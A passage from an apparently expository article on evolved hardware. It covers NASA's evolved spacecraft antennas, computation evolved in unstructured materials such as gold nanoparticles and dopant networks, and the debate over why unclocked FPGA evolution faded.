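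The group's accounts of that comparison differ. Hornby wrote in a 2004 award entry that the evolved antenna met the mission requirements and the helix did not, but the entry's abstract describes their performance as comparable. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011) say in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* that both evolved antennas outperformed the helix.

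The 2003 paper helps explain the difference. Besides the requirements, the mission had issued a "desired" gain pattern that rose to 4 dBic at 90°, and its managers were willing to accept an antenna closer to that pattern. The contractor designed for the desired pattern, and its helix achieved high gain between 75° and 90° at the transmit frequency. The evolutionary algorithms optimized for the required pattern. Each antenna did better on the pattern it was designed for, so the helix's failure to meet the requirements is weak evidence about the skill of its human designers.

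The evolved antenna was simpler in that it needed no phasing circuit, which supplies the parts of an antenna with signals at different points in their cycle, and probably no separate network to match its impedance. Designing and building a prototype took about three person-months, compared with five for the helix. The three-month figure probably leaves out most of the work on the software, since SpaceRef reports that four computer scientists spent two years developing it.

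### A new orbit

ST5 was originally going to share a rocket with a larger payload and travel in a long elliptical orbit that reached about 35,000 km above the equator. No suitable ride became available (Carlisle, Webb and Slavin, *Space Technology 5*, 2004), so NASA gave the mission its own Pegasus rocket, which could not reach the planned orbit. The new orbit passed near the poles at altitudes from about 300 to 4,500 km. By this time the satellites were two years past their critical design review, and the engineers wanted to change as little of the hardware as possible.

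The antenna needed to change because the Earth would appear in different directions from the new orbit. Each satellite had one antenna facing north and another facing south. Much of the communication went through McMurdo station in Antarctica. A satellite over Antarctica has the Earth on its north side, so its north-facing antenna points almost straight down. The original requirements did not cover that direction, and the new ones added a minimum gain of −5 dBic from 0° to 40°.

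ST5-3-10 could not meet this requirement, and neither could any other antenna with four identical arms and a single feed. Each arm has a copy on the opposite side, rotated by 180 degrees. Any sideways current in one arm is therefore matched by an equal and opposite current in the other, and their fields cancel along the axis. Vertical currents don't radiate along the axis either, so the gain in that direction is zero regardless of how the arms bend.

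Linden, Hornby and colleagues therefore switched to a single arm. They also ruled out branches, which had been hard to build precisely enough. The VSWR part of the score stayed the same, but they rewrote the gain part so that each angle had its own target $T$, lower limit $L$ and weight $w$. The penalty in each direction was

$$p = w \times \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } g \ge T \\ T - g & \text{if } L \le g < T \\ (T - L) + 3(L - g) & \text{if } g < L \end{cases}$$

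The target gain was 2 dBic from 0° to 80°, and the limit was 0 dBic. At the transmit frequency, the weight was 0.4 from 0° to 35° and at least 3 from 40° to 80°, with a maximum of 4 at 70°. At 70°, a gain of 1 dBic therefore added a penalty of 4 points, and a gain of −1 dBic added 20. At 0°, a gain of −1 dBic added only 2. This scoring allowed the search to trade weaker gain near the axis for better gain farther out, which was also acceptable for the mission.

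The satellites would spin at tens of revolutions a minute, so an uneven antenna pattern would make the signal rise and fall with every turn. The group replaced the factor for weak spots with one based on the standard deviation of the gain around each circle of constant angle. This favored patterns that looked the same from every side, which a single bent wire doesn't automatically produce.

The requirements changed while the first antennas were going through flight qualification. Within a month, according to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the group had designed two new antennas and built and tested prototypes. NASA approved one of the two, ST5-33-142-7, for the mission. *Evolutionary design of a single-wire circularly-polarized X-band antenna* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2005) also describes the redesign.

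The quick redesign is better evidence of the method's practical value than the first comparison with the helix. The requirements changed for reasons unrelated to the antenna, and the group could reuse its software with modest changes. People still made the important decision to abandon the four arms. Changing only the fitness function would have failed, because no genotype in the old encoding described an antenna with any gain along its axis.

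### Tests and flight

The evolved antenna was approved on the basis of tests, without the explanation of its shape that an engineer could give for a conventional design. The chamber measurements at Goddard confirmed that ST5-33-142-7 met the new requirements. Carlisle and Webb report in *Space Technology 5* that every component went through a full qualification program before assembly. The assembled satellites then went through vibration, shock, vacuum, temperature and electromagnetic interference tests.

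Tests could replace a design rationale because a wire antenna is much easier to test than the tone circuit. It is passive and has no internal state that could build up unnoticed over months of operation. Its response at a given frequency stays the same as long as its shape, materials and surroundings do. Measuring that response in all directions at the two working frequencies covers nearly everything the antenna has to do electrically. The remaining risk is that the wire will bend or break, which vibration tests check for.

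Temperature also has little effect on a wire antenna. Warming a copper antenna by 100 degrees would lengthen it by about 0.17 percent and shift its frequency by about 14 MHz at 8,470 MHz. By comparison, the tone circuit's frequency limits moved by at least 6 percent per degree.

Linden and colleagues also measured pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite, which included the nearby structure that the search had ignored. Two helices were 38 percent efficient, a helix and an evolved antenna 80 percent, and two evolved antennas 93 percent. The evolved antenna was clearly better on this measure, but these figures don't isolate how much better one antenna is than the other. A splitter divided the power equally between the two antennas, so if efficiency depended only on losses in each antenna, the mixed pair should have scored about 66 percent, the average of the other two pairs' figures.

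Each satellite carried one evolved antenna, facing north, and one helix, facing south. The helix still had the beam shape its designers had chosen for the original orbit, so the comparison favored the evolved antenna. Carlisle and Webb write that the evolved antennas "performed very well" and that the mission used them extensively until it ended in June 2006. Linden and colleagues call them the first evolved hardware in space and the first evolved antennas deployed for any purpose.

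### TDRS-C and the Moon

Lohn's group next designed an antenna for TDRS-C, a planned continuation of the satellites that relay data between NASA's spacecraft and the ground. The mission required a phased array of 46 small antennas, called elements, that work together to form a beam. Each element needed a gain of more than 15 dBic straight ahead, more than 10 dBic at 20° to the side, and less than 5 dBic beyond 30°.

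In *Evolutionary Design of a Phased Array Antenna Element*, Globus, Linden and Lohn describe a much more constrained search than the one for ST5. They started from the Yagi, a standard design used in rooftop television antennas, in which a row of metal rods concentrates the signal from one driven rod. They replaced the rods with crosses to allow circular polarization. The genotype was a list of numbers that set the antenna's total height and the size and spacing of each cross.

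About 150 separate evolutionary runs tested up to 50,000 designs each. The winners then went through hill climbing, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, and the best 23 went through it again. The whole process allowed for nearly 25 million simulations. Most of the 23 came close to the specification, and one exceeded it. Globus and colleagues included an extra 0.25 decibels of gain in the scoring target because "simulation is never completely accurate." They also checked the best design in a more accurate simulator and made small adjustments before building it.

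The finished element was 47 cm high with 15 crosses, and chamber measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The original specification called for two types of element, one for receiving only and one for both transmitting and receiving, but this design satisfied both. The group left the mission's managers to choose between this element and a human design. Friedrich, in *Antennas Prove Feasibility Of Future Space Arrays*, describes three conventional candidates that NASA's Glenn Research Center built for the same array, including a helix and a horn. Neither account reports that the evolved element flew.

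Other evolved antennas flew on LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that studied the Moon's thin atmosphere in 2013 and 2014. Kuroda, Allard and colleagues (2014), in *Comm for Small Sats*, report that all three of its antennas were evolved. Two covered nearly all directions, and the third sent data faster in a narrower beam. The developers also produced a version for IRIS, a solar observatory launched in 2013.

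LADEE relied more heavily on evolved antennas than ST5 did, because it carried no conventional antenna alongside them. In *Automated Synthesis of a Lunar Satellite Antenna System*, Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2015) report 65 percent more downlink coverage and a 44 percent cost saving compared with the conventional antennas NASA had considered. They also report that the evolved antennas performed above expectations.

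In a more detailed account of the flight, Kuroda and colleagues report that the team listed the evolved antennas as a risk before launch because the designs were new and had never flown. The team accepted the risk, and no problem occurred. Tests early in the mission showed a slight shift between the predicted and actual gain patterns, but it hardly mattered because the radio link had plenty of power to spare. This was partly because the mission mostly used 34-meter ground antennas, which collect about 3.6 times as much signal as the 18-meter one in the original plan. The flight therefore shows that the antennas were reliable, but it was not a demanding test of the simulator's accuracy.

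### Is the antenna incomprehensible?

Before the ST5 launch, Lohn told SpaceRef that the software might produce designs "that no human designer would ever think of." An antenna engineer can still explain a good deal about the ST5 antenna.

The engineer can calculate the current at every point of the wire and the signal the antenna sends in every direction, and can move any bend in the simulator to see what gets worse. Some of the explanation is general and needs no simulation, like the symmetry argument that ruled out the four-armed design. Circular polarization can also be explained this way. Two wires at right angles produce it if their currents are a quarter of a cycle apart. A conventional design can create that delay with a phasing circuit, but in a bent wire it can come from the time the signal takes to travel along the wire.

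The engineer can't assign each bend a separate function, even though no physics is missing from the model. In the equations the simulator solves, the current in every segment depends on the currents in all the others, so changing one bend alters the impedance match, the polarization and the gain together. With the tone circuit, Thompson and Layzell could assign roles to the main parts but could not identify the effect that kept time.

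The engineer also can't say why a bend has a particular angle, except that the whole antenna scored well with it. There may be no better explanation. The two antennas built for the original orbit had different shapes, one with branches and one without, but performed very similarly, according to Hornby's award entry. Many shapes would presumably have worked, and which one the search found depended largely on chance.

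Lohn and colleagues note that human antenna designers also use optimization software, though they have to start it close to a good design. There is no reason for the exact dimensions this software settles on either, beyond the fact that they worked. The designer can still explain the starting shape. The evolved Yagi can be explained in a similar way, because its principle is well known even though nobody chose its 15 sizes and spacings. For the ST5 antenna, people chose a single unbranched wire standing on a metal deck, and the search determined the rest.

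## Evolving computation in unstructured materials

Engineers designed Thompson's FPGA to behave digitally, but evolution produced a tone discriminator on it partly because the search was not restricted to digital behavior. In 2002, Julian Miller and Keith Downing suggested that a search that can use unmodeled physical effects may not need a designed circuit at all, and could configure a piece of material directly. They called this evolution in materio. In *Evolution in Materio*, they argue that human designers have perfected electronic components for their own methods, so researchers who evolve circuits have been "abusing such components." They expected evolution to do better in a material with richer physics, perhaps one not normally used in electronics.

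The FPGA results support only part of this argument. They show that a search can use effects outside the designer's model, but the chip also had useful properties that many materials lack. Its gates amplify, and Thompson could reset it between tests and control it with 1,800 separate bits. A material with rich physics is less useful if the search can't control it or return it to a known state.

### How a search configures a material

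Experimenters place the material in contact with a set of electrodes. Some electrodes carry the input signals, others hold configuration voltages, and one or more supply the output. An ordinary computer runs the evolutionary algorithm, which chooses the configuration voltages and sometimes also which electrode does which job. The computer applies test inputs, measures the output and calculates a fitness score. For two inputs and one output current, the arrangement amounts to

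$$I = f(x_1, x_2;\, V_1, \dots, V_n)$$

The material determines the function $f$, and the search can change only the voltages $V_1$ to $V_n$. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes the material as a black box, because the experimenter doesn't need to know $f$.

For many tasks, $f$ has to be nonlinear. Suppose the material behaves like a network of ordinary resistors, so that $I = a x_1 + b x_2 + c$, where the configuration voltages set $c$. Then, whatever the voltages are,

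$$I(0,0) + I(1,1) = I(0,1) + I(1,0)$$

An XOR gate should output 1 when exactly one input is 1. This would require both currents on the right side of the equation to be above some threshold and both on the left to be below it, which is impossible if the equation holds.

### A liquid crystal display

Simon Harding and Miller tried the method on a liquid crystal display removed from its controller. A later paper they wrote with Edward Rietman, also titled *Evolution in Materio*, describes the experiment. Switches could connect each of 64 contacts on the display to one of eight lines or leave it unconnected. One line carried the input, one carried the output, and one was grounded. The genotype specified the connections and the voltages on the other five lines, which could be between −10 and 10 volts. The algorithm used 40 candidates and ran for up to 100 generations, each taking about a minute.

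The task was a version of Thompson's, with tones of 100 Hz and 5 kHz. A candidate's score was the percentage of readings on the correct side of 0.1 volts. The best result was unstable, but its output was correct most of the time for both tones. In a shorter *Evolution in Materio* paper, the same researchers say that evolving a discriminator was easier in the display than in an FPGA. The comparison favors the display, because its tones differed by a factor of 50 instead of 10 and its output was much less clean.

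Harding and Miller assumed that the display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors. If so, the task was the easy version that Thompson had ruled out by allowing no outside components. They also thought the switches' own capacitance, about 20 picofarads, was too small to matter. With the 4.7-kilohm protective resistors on the contacts, it would filter only signals above about 1.7 MHz. But liquid crystal conducts very poorly, and with 11 megohms in the path, the cutoff would fall to about 700 Hz, between the two tones. Harding and Miller wrote that more work was needed to prove that the liquid crystal was responsible.

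They also evolved a controller that steered a simulated robot around obstacles, and logic gates that were slow and sometimes stopped working. They concluded that liquid crystal was a poor choice for ordinary logic.

### Gold particles near absolute zero

Wilfred van der Wiel's group at the University of Twente got much better logic gates from gold. *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (2015) describes a disordered patch of gold particles, each 20 nanometers across, separated by insulating molecules. The genotype was a set of six control voltages, which the algorithm could change to turn the same patch into any two-input logic gate. According to Phys.org's *Researchers use disordered matter for computation* (2015), the patch had up to 100 particles, and a search usually took fewer than 200 generations, or about an hour. Physics Today's *Clump of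 gold nanoparticles acts as energy efficient logic gates* reports that the group also found a set of voltages that made the patch add two bits.

The experiment ran at about 0.3 degrees above absolute zero. Putting an extra electron on a tiny particle takes energy, and at that temperature the electrons don't have enough heat energy to overcome this barrier, so the voltages determine whether current can pass. Each particle then acts as a strongly nonlinear switch. Van der Wiel told New Atlas that 20-nanometer particles need temperatures below about 5 kelvins and that smaller ones could work at room temperature. Electrons have about 60 times as much heat energy at room temperature as at 5 kelvins, so the barrier would have to be far higher.

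These gates are the clearest example in this section of a material performing computation. They include XOR, which no network of plain resistors can produce, so the particles must provide the nonlinearity. The group estimates that a conventional version of the reconfigurable gate would need about ten transistors, but this comparison excludes the refrigerator, the six voltage sources and the equipment that reads the output current.

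### Nanotubes that move during the search

In the display and the gold patch, the search changed voltages but left the material's structure essentially unchanged. Massey, Kotsialos and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Electronic Circuits using Carbon Nanotube Composites*, used a material whose structure changes during the search. They mixed conducting carbon nanotubes into liquid crystal and placed a drop on an array of electrodes. An electric field aligns the nanotubes and creates new conducting paths, so testing one candidate can change the material used to test the next. Pask's iron threads changed in a similar way.

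The task was to sort pairs of voltages into two groups, which a single threshold on one voltage could do perfectly. The error started at the chance level of 50 percent, and the best candidate reached 23 percent after 45 minutes. Then the nanotubes suddenly rearranged and the error rose to 48 percent. The search recovered and found a solution with a 16 percent error between 164 and 199 minutes into the run. This is poor for such an easy task, but Massey and colleagues mainly wanted to show under a microscope that the structure changed along with the performance.

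The same laboratory at Durham University later got much lower errors with a higher concentration of nanotubes. In *Solving Binary Classification Problems with Carbon Nanotube / Liquid Crystal Composites*, Vissol-Gaudin, Kotsialos and colleagues trained samples on 800 points and tested them on 4,000 others. Software turned the material's two output currents, $I_1$ and $I_2$, into an answer using a number $R$ that the search also chose.

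| Groups to separate | Software rule for group 1 | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly apart | $I_1 > R I_2$ | 0.05% |
| Partly overlapping | $I_1 > R I_2$ | 4.0% |
| Divided by a diagonal line | $I_1 x_1 + I_2 x_2 > R$ | 0.6% |
| Divided by a curve | $I_1 x_1 + I_2 x_2 > R$ | 1.2% |

In the overlapping case, some points could belong to either group, so about 3.3 percentage points of the 4.0 percent error were unavoidable.

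The rule for the two harder tasks accounts for much of the classification. Even if the currents never changed, it would divide the points with a straight line. If the material were just a resistor network, each current would be a weighted sum of the voltages, and multiplying it by the inputs would produce squares and products such as $x_1 x_2$. The boundary could then be a curve, including a hyperbola, the shape that divided the groups in the last task.

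Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues ran controls with an array of fixed resistors and with liquid crystal alone. The error stayed near 50 percent in both, so the nanotubes contributed something that neither control could. But a suitable resistor network should manage at least the easiest task, since a weighted sum is enough to separate the groups. The resistors may have failed more because of how they were connected than because the task requires nanotubes. A stronger control would have let the search also choose the resistors' values.

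### From evolution to learned models

Massey and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm because they had no mathematical model of their material. With a model, a computer can calculate how a small change in each voltage would affect the error $E$, and adjust all the voltages at once:

$$V_k \leftarrow V_k - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial V_k}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. An evolutionary algorithm uses only the overall score of each set of voltages, so it becomes much slower than this gradient method when there are hundreds of voltages to set.

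The Twente group has largely made this change. It also replaced gold with silicon containing scattered boron atoms, called dopants. Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* describes a version in which electrons hop between the boron atoms and seven electrodes control the current that reaches an eighth. Newer devices work at room temperature. The University of Twente's *Material that listens* notes that existing chip factories could make them because they use standard silicon.

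Escudero, Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Analogue Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks based on Reconfigurable Nonlinear-Processing Units*, measured six of these devices, each 300 nanometers across, and trained a neural network to imitate each one. Each network predicts the output current from the seven electrode voltages, and has five layers of 90 artificial neurons, with about 34,000 adjustable parameters in total. The researchers used gradients calculated through these models to find voltages for approximating mathematical functions and classifying data, then tested some of the results on a real device.

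van den Belt, Escudero and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection*, also used gradients to decide which electrode should receive which signal, a choice that Harding and Miller had left to evolution. In simulated networks of dopant devices, this raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 94.5 to 96.9 percent, and on a harder set of small color photographs from 62.8 to 68.0 percent. For comparison, a plain linear classifier in software gets about 92 percent of the digits right.

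Researchers still use evolution for some materials, though often in simulation. *Optimization of a Hydrodynamic Computational Reservoir through Evolution* (2023) applies it to a simulated water surface, with a real one planned. *A simulation tool for evolving functionalities in disordered nanoparticle networks* combines a genetic algorithm with a physical model of electrons moving between gold particles. *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality* (Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer, 2023) also simulates gold networks that act as logic gates, using established single-electron physics. These models now describe the physics of the gold gates, which researchers originally found without them.

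A learned model predicts the current without explaining how the electrons produce it, and it covers only what was measured. Escudero and colleagues' model takes seven voltages as inputs but has no input for temperature or age, so it can't represent the effects of either. It also describes the current only after the device has settled, so brief transients remain unmodeled.

Training on such a model is extrinsic search, even though the model comes from measurements of real hardware. Gradient search on such a model could not have found the tone circuit, which relied on what happened in the first 100 nanoseconds after a pulse. The Twente researchers gave up that kind of discovery so that they could train much larger networks.

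### How much of the computation does the material do?

The best measurements come from speech recognition. In *Analogue speech recognition based on physical computing*, Zolfagharinejad, Büchel and colleagues (2025) passed recordings of spoken digits through a dopant device before a neural network classified them. They set the device's control voltages at random instead of using evolution or gradients, and repeated the process with up to 64 different settings, each of which transformed the sound differently.

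The preprint, *In-materia speech recognition* (2024), reports that a linear classifier identified about 18 percent of the digits from the raw sound, where guessing would get 10 percent. With 32 outputs from the device, it identified about 60 percent. Replacing the device with a layer of software trained for the task improved this by only 3 percentage points, so the material was roughly as useful as one trained layer. Reaching 98.5 percent took 64 outputs and a two-layer neural network.

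On a harder test with spoken commands, a five-layer network without the device got 84.5 percent right using about 5 million multiplications per recording. A four-layer network with the device got 83.5 percent right using 2.28 million. By this measure, the material replaced a little over half of the arithmetic, while accuracy fell by one percentage point.

The device's contribution also depends partly on the wiring around it. To recognize speech, the system has to retain information about the sound for a few milliseconds, and this memory depends on 10 to 100 picofarads of capacitance in the readout circuit. With 50 picofarads, a resistance of 20 megohms gives a delay of about a millisecond. The dopant network's resistance changes with the voltages, which makes the response nonlinear and adjustable. Without the capacitance, however, the network would lose much of its memory. In earlier experiments,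 the researchers had used an amplifier that effectively removed this capacitance to get a fast response.

The material used only about 300 nanojoules per recording, while the chip that ran the neural network used about 78 microjoules, or 260 times as much. Improving the material would therefore save almost no energy unless the rest of the system improved too. The material may still have done more than 1 percent of the computing, since it may use less energy for the same amount of computation. Escudero and colleagues found the same problem in their design, where a dopant device uses about 50 nanowatts and the amplifier that reads a group of them uses 94 microwatts. Their estimate of a hundredfold energy saving over a digital circuit includes these parts, but they have not built the complete system. They tested their networks by using one physical device for each position in the network in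 turn, while conventional equipment stored and added the results.

*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* treats the evolutionary search as a kind of preprocessing and argues that the time it takes is the crucial measure of speed for evolution in materio. An hour's search for a logic gate is acceptable if the gate then works for years, but not if the search has to be repeated every day.

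### Stability and transfer between samples

Harding and Miller's discriminator failed this test. A successful configuration no longer worked when they reloaded it into the display, although two or three more generations of evolution restored it. They didn't know whether the liquid crystal or another part of the system caused the failure. Layzell's oscillators had a similar problem, because the genotype did not record everything the working circuit depended on.

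In the nanotube mixtures, part of the missing information is in how the nanotubes are arranged. Vissol-Gaudin and colleagues trained a sample to separate two distinct groups, with an error of 1.0 percent, and then trained it on the overlapping groups. When they restored the original voltages, the error on the first task fell to 0.23 percent. In another sample, the second training used the groups divided by a curve, and the error on the first task rose from 0.74 to 4.3 percent. The same voltages can perform better or worse depending on the sample's history. Some mixtures hold their structure for a while, and *Evolutionary computation based on nanocomposite training* (2020) reports devices that could still classify data more than several hours after training, without any configuration voltages.

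Solid devices also drift, though less. Escudero and colleagues had to recalibrate their networks on the real device to correct for small errors in the model and changes caused by temperature or aging. They kept the control voltages fixed and retrained only the gains that scale the outputs of the last layer of devices, which is much quicker than a new search.

Several groups report that their method works on different samples, but this usually means that they trained each sample separately. The Durham group replaced the nanotube mixture between most experiments and got reproducible results by retraining. The Twente group writes that evolution "works around" differences between gold networks, which it can do by finding new voltages for each network. Neither result shows that voltages found for one sample would work on another, and evolved circuits did not transfer reliably even between mass-produced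 FPGAs.

The closest evidence on transfer between devices comes from van den Belt and colleagues, who trained small networks 250 times for each of two tasks, using models of two dopant devices. Of the 210 ways to assign signals to electrodes, the five most common accounted for 22 to 50 percent of the trained networks, compared with about 2.4 percent if all had been equally likely. The most common assignments differed between the two devices, so an assignment chosen for one device is unlikely to be the best for another, though it might still work. They did not measure how much accuracy a network would lose if its settings were copied to the other device.

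## Two arguments drawn from evolved hardware, and objections to them

Miller and Downing's proposal to evolve computation in raw materials extended an argument that Thompson's group had already made about circuits. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, put it as three hypotheses:

- Conventional methods work in constrained regions of the space of possible circuits and never consider most of it.
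- Evolutionary algorithms can explore some of the rest, so they might find better designs.
- In practice, evolutionary algorithms can produce designs that are beyond conventional methods and in some sense better.

They concluded that conventional methods do miss most of the space and that evolution can explore some of it. They were less sure that exploring it produces better designs in practice, which they called a good working hypothesis. They also wrote that useful but radically unconventional circuits were "in sight."

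Writers on AI have drawn a different argument from the same experiments, about whether other optimizers might produce solutions with hidden dependencies like those of the evolved circuits.

### What design rules leave out

Engineers clearly search only a small part of the space of possible circuits. Almost any random setting of the 1,800 bits in Thompson's experiment creates loops with no clock, and a digital designer rejects all of those settings outright. Gordon and Bentley see this as a growing problem. As circuits get more complex, companies can hire more and better designers or have designers work at a higher level of abstraction, for example in languages that describe a circuit's behavior. More abstraction leaves more of what the components can do unused.

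Leaving physical behavior unused is a loss only if that behavior would have been useful. Design rules make circuits require more components, but they let a manufacturer use one design on every chip. The tone circuit's 32 cells are less than 1 percent of the XC6216's 4,096, so a saving on that scale would hardly matter unless it allowed a smaller chip or much lower power. Most of the circuits that design rules exclude are also useless, as Thompson's random starting population showed.

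### Was the tone circuit smaller than a human design?

Thompson claimed cautiously that a human designer would need much more silicon, but Gordon and Bentley repeat the claim without his caveat. Thompson's paper does not compare the evolved circuit with one that a person designed under the same limits, and a rough sketch suggests that such a circuit might not be much bigger.

A designer could build a clock out of the cells themselves. Three inverting cells in a ring, each with a delay of 5 nanoseconds, oscillate with a period of 30 nanoseconds, because a signal has to go around twice to complete a cycle. While the input is high, a chain of 13 stages counts these cycles, with each stage switching half as often as the one before it. The last stage switches on after

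$$2^{12} \times 30\ \text{ns} \approx 123\ \mu\text{s}$$

and then stops the ring so that the count can't run on. A pulse of the faster tone lasts 50 microseconds and a pulse of the slower one lasts 500, so the state of the last stage when the input falls identifies the tone. Each stage needs two cells that store a bit, and perhaps another to reset it between pulses. With two more cells to hold the output, the total is between 31 and 44.

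This count leaves out wiring, which could take many more cells on a chip where each cell connects only to its neighbors. But counting the cycles of an oscillator is a standard technique, and it makes the estimate Taubes reported, of 10 to 100 times as many logic elements, look far too high. The counter would also be much more robust than the evolved circuit. Its timing would drift with temperature, but its gates could slow to a quarter of their normal speed or run twice as fast before it misidentified a tone.

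The robot controller that Thompson's group evolved is better evidence that dropping design rules can help. The group evolved it on the same architecture with and without the usual constraints, and without them the search exploited the extra capabilities of the hardware. According to Gordon and Bentley, the genotype determined whether the clock controlled the circuit's changes of state. The result mixed clocked and unclocked behavior, and a fully clocked controller with so few parts could not have done the same. However, evolution produced both versions, so the experiment doesn't compare evolution with a human designer.

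Miller's group did compare evolved circuits with conventional ones, but its evolved circuits used no unusual physics. Working in simulation, the group evolved two-bit and three-bit multipliers that were much more compact than traditional designs. It allowed XOR gates and multiplexers as basic parts, while the standard methods for simplifying logic work best with AND, OR and NOT.

### Larger circuits and longer tests

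Gordon and Bentley report that even a three-bit multiplier, which multiplies numbers no larger than 7, was difficult to evolve. Larger multipliers are harder partly because they take longer to test. A 16-bit multiplier has 4.3 billion input combinations, compared with 64 for a three-bit one. At a million combinations a second, one complete test of a 16-bit multiplier would take 72 minutes, and 250,000 tests, the number in the tone experiment, would take 34 years. Testing only a sample doesn't solve the problem if the circuit can still give wrong answers for the untested combinations, as happened with the three-bit multiplier.

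Higuchi's group thought long genotypes also slowed the search, and proposed evolving circuits from larger ready-made blocks instead of gates. Thompson objected that larger blocks make each mutation a bigger change. The search then loses the small improvements it depends on, and in the extreme case becomes random. Larger blocks also rule out any design that depends on the details inside them. Thompson argued that evolution could search much larger spaces than Higuchi's group assumed, because neutral mutations let a population move through them.

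The tone experiment supports Thompson's view, but only for a genotype of 1,800 bits. The 96 logic blocks available on the iCE40 have 82,944 configuration bits in total. Whitley and colleagues considered this search space far too large to search in a reasonable time, so they heavily restricted the wiring and logic. Even then, a group of blocks could develop without affecting the score until a single new connection joined it to the output, and the score then rose or fell sharply.

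Jim Torresen tried dividing a character recognition task into parts and evolving a circuit for each, with promising results. But a person has to decide how to divide the task, and Thompson had hoped evolution would make that step unnecessary.

Thompson's answer to long test times was to choose faster tasks. Audio tones are slow for electronics, and a circuit must be tested over many cycles to get a meaningful score. If the signals were a thousand times faster, each five-second test could take 5 milliseconds, and all 250,000 tests would take about 21 minutes. This works only if the chip also loads quickly, as Thompson's did. Faster signals don't shorten the time needed to check for slow changes such as aging.

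### The cost of trusting an evolved circuit

Gordon and Bentley mention that Thompson and Layzell spent months analyzing the tone circuit. The analysis partly explained how 32 cells worked and gave good evidence that they wouldn't suddenly malfunction. Little of it would carry over to another evolved circuit, which might keep time in a completely different way. Conventional engineers do this kind of work once for each type of chip, when they establish that the design rules work on it, and every later design that follows the rules benefits.

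Engineers can limit the harm from an evolved circuit's failures by putting it inside a system that recovers from errors. A monitor simple enough to verify thoroughly detects a failure and resets the circuit to a safe state. This is practical when failures are easy to recognize, such as an output that never settles, but much less useful when the output looks normal and is wrong. To detect that the tone circuit had identified the wrong tone, the monitor would have to be a tone discriminator itself.

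Evolution can also select for robustness, and Thompson and colleagues included a strategy for this in their 1999 case. The later circuit that worked on four chips had a clock available, and a digital simulator could reproduce its behavior. Gordon and Bentley report Thompson's interpretation that evolution can find digital designs outside the range that human digital designers explore. If he is right, engineers could have unusual designs that are as robust as conventional ones. That would be useful, but more modest than what Thompson and colleagues argued for in 1999, because the gain would no longer come from the free use of physics.

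The evolved antennas are the best evidence that evolution can produce useful, unconventional designs. But they evolved in simulation, and an antenna needs far less verification than a circuit with feedback. None of the unclocked FPGA circuits discussed here went into a product.

### Why the work on FPGAs faded

Thompson's work attracted attention well beyond the field. The journalist Peter Clarke remembered being excited to read about it in the mid-1990s, but his EE Times column *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?* (Clarke, 2012) was about a field that seemed to have disappeared. Whitley and colleagues reply that the field had only moved to areas that drew less notice. They agree that evolution of unclocked circuits on FPGAs had almost stopped, but they disagree with other researchers about why.

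Whitley and colleagues single out a 2018 review by Haddow and Tyrrell, which they say emphasizes the difficulty of scaling up, long evaluation times and other technical problems. They think the main cause was the loss of the chip. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after Thompson's experiments, and for cost and security reasons, FPGA manufacturers stopped publishing their bitstream formats and began to encrypt bitstreams.

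Later events support this explanation. Reverse engineers presented the iCE40's bitstream format in 2015, and by 2022 groups in the United States and Germany were evolving unclocked circuits on the iCE40, so the scaling problem had evidently not deterred them. Their circuits loaded much more slowly than Thompson's, so some of the long evaluation times that critics complain about may result from the loss of his chip.

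But other hardware remained available, including the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's own transistor arrays and Layzell's motherboard. Whitley and colleagues point out that such devices were never as accessible as FPGAs. That can explain why fewer people did the experiments, but not why the evolved circuits stayed small. By around 2010, evolved circuits in general were still about as complex as those of 15 years earlier and seldom competed with conventional designs. This was also true of circuits evolved in simulation, where no manufacturer could withdraw the platform.

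Researchers could still run some experiments on chips with closed bitstreams. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues evolved unclocked networks on a modern Xilinx chip by fixing the wiring and changing only the lookup tables. Other researchers built a "virtual" reconfigurable circuit on top of an ordinary FPGA design and let evolution change its documented settings. A virtual circuit avoids the need to know the manufacturer's secret bitstream format, but it also keeps evolution from exploiting most of the chip's physics.

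The withdrawal of the XC6200 was also partly commercial. The chips apparently sold poorly, and university laboratories, which bought only a few at a time, were a small market. If evolved circuits had been valuable to industry by then, someone would have had reason to keep making a suitable chip. Whitley and colleagues say that evolution in simulation dominates because manufacturers need designs that don't depend on the individual device. The loss of the chip explains well why the experiments stopped when they did, but it doesn't explain well why industry didn't take up evolved circuits, since a circuit tailored to one chip would have been hard to sell even with the XC6200 still in production.

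### What an optimizer can come to depend on

The argument about optimizers in general is that a search can come to depend on an influence nobody has inspected. A genetic algorithm selects candidates only by their scores, and a score reflects everything that affects the measured behavior, whether or not the designer's model includes it. A real device has more of these influences than anyone can list, and a high score doesn't reveal which ones a candidate depends on.

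*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Joel Lehman and many other researchers, introduces Thompson's experiment with a case that involved no special hardware. An evolved program appeared to have too few rules for its task. The researchers suspected a flaw in the scoring, but the program was correct in every possible case. It relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules, so it didn't need to state conditions that the order already guaranteed. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution offloaded some of its work onto "implicit conditions," and they see the tone circuit's use of its chip and surroundings the same way.

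The tone circuit depended less strictly on the laboratory's temperature than they claim, but it did depend on temperature without anyone intending it to, which is all their argument requires.

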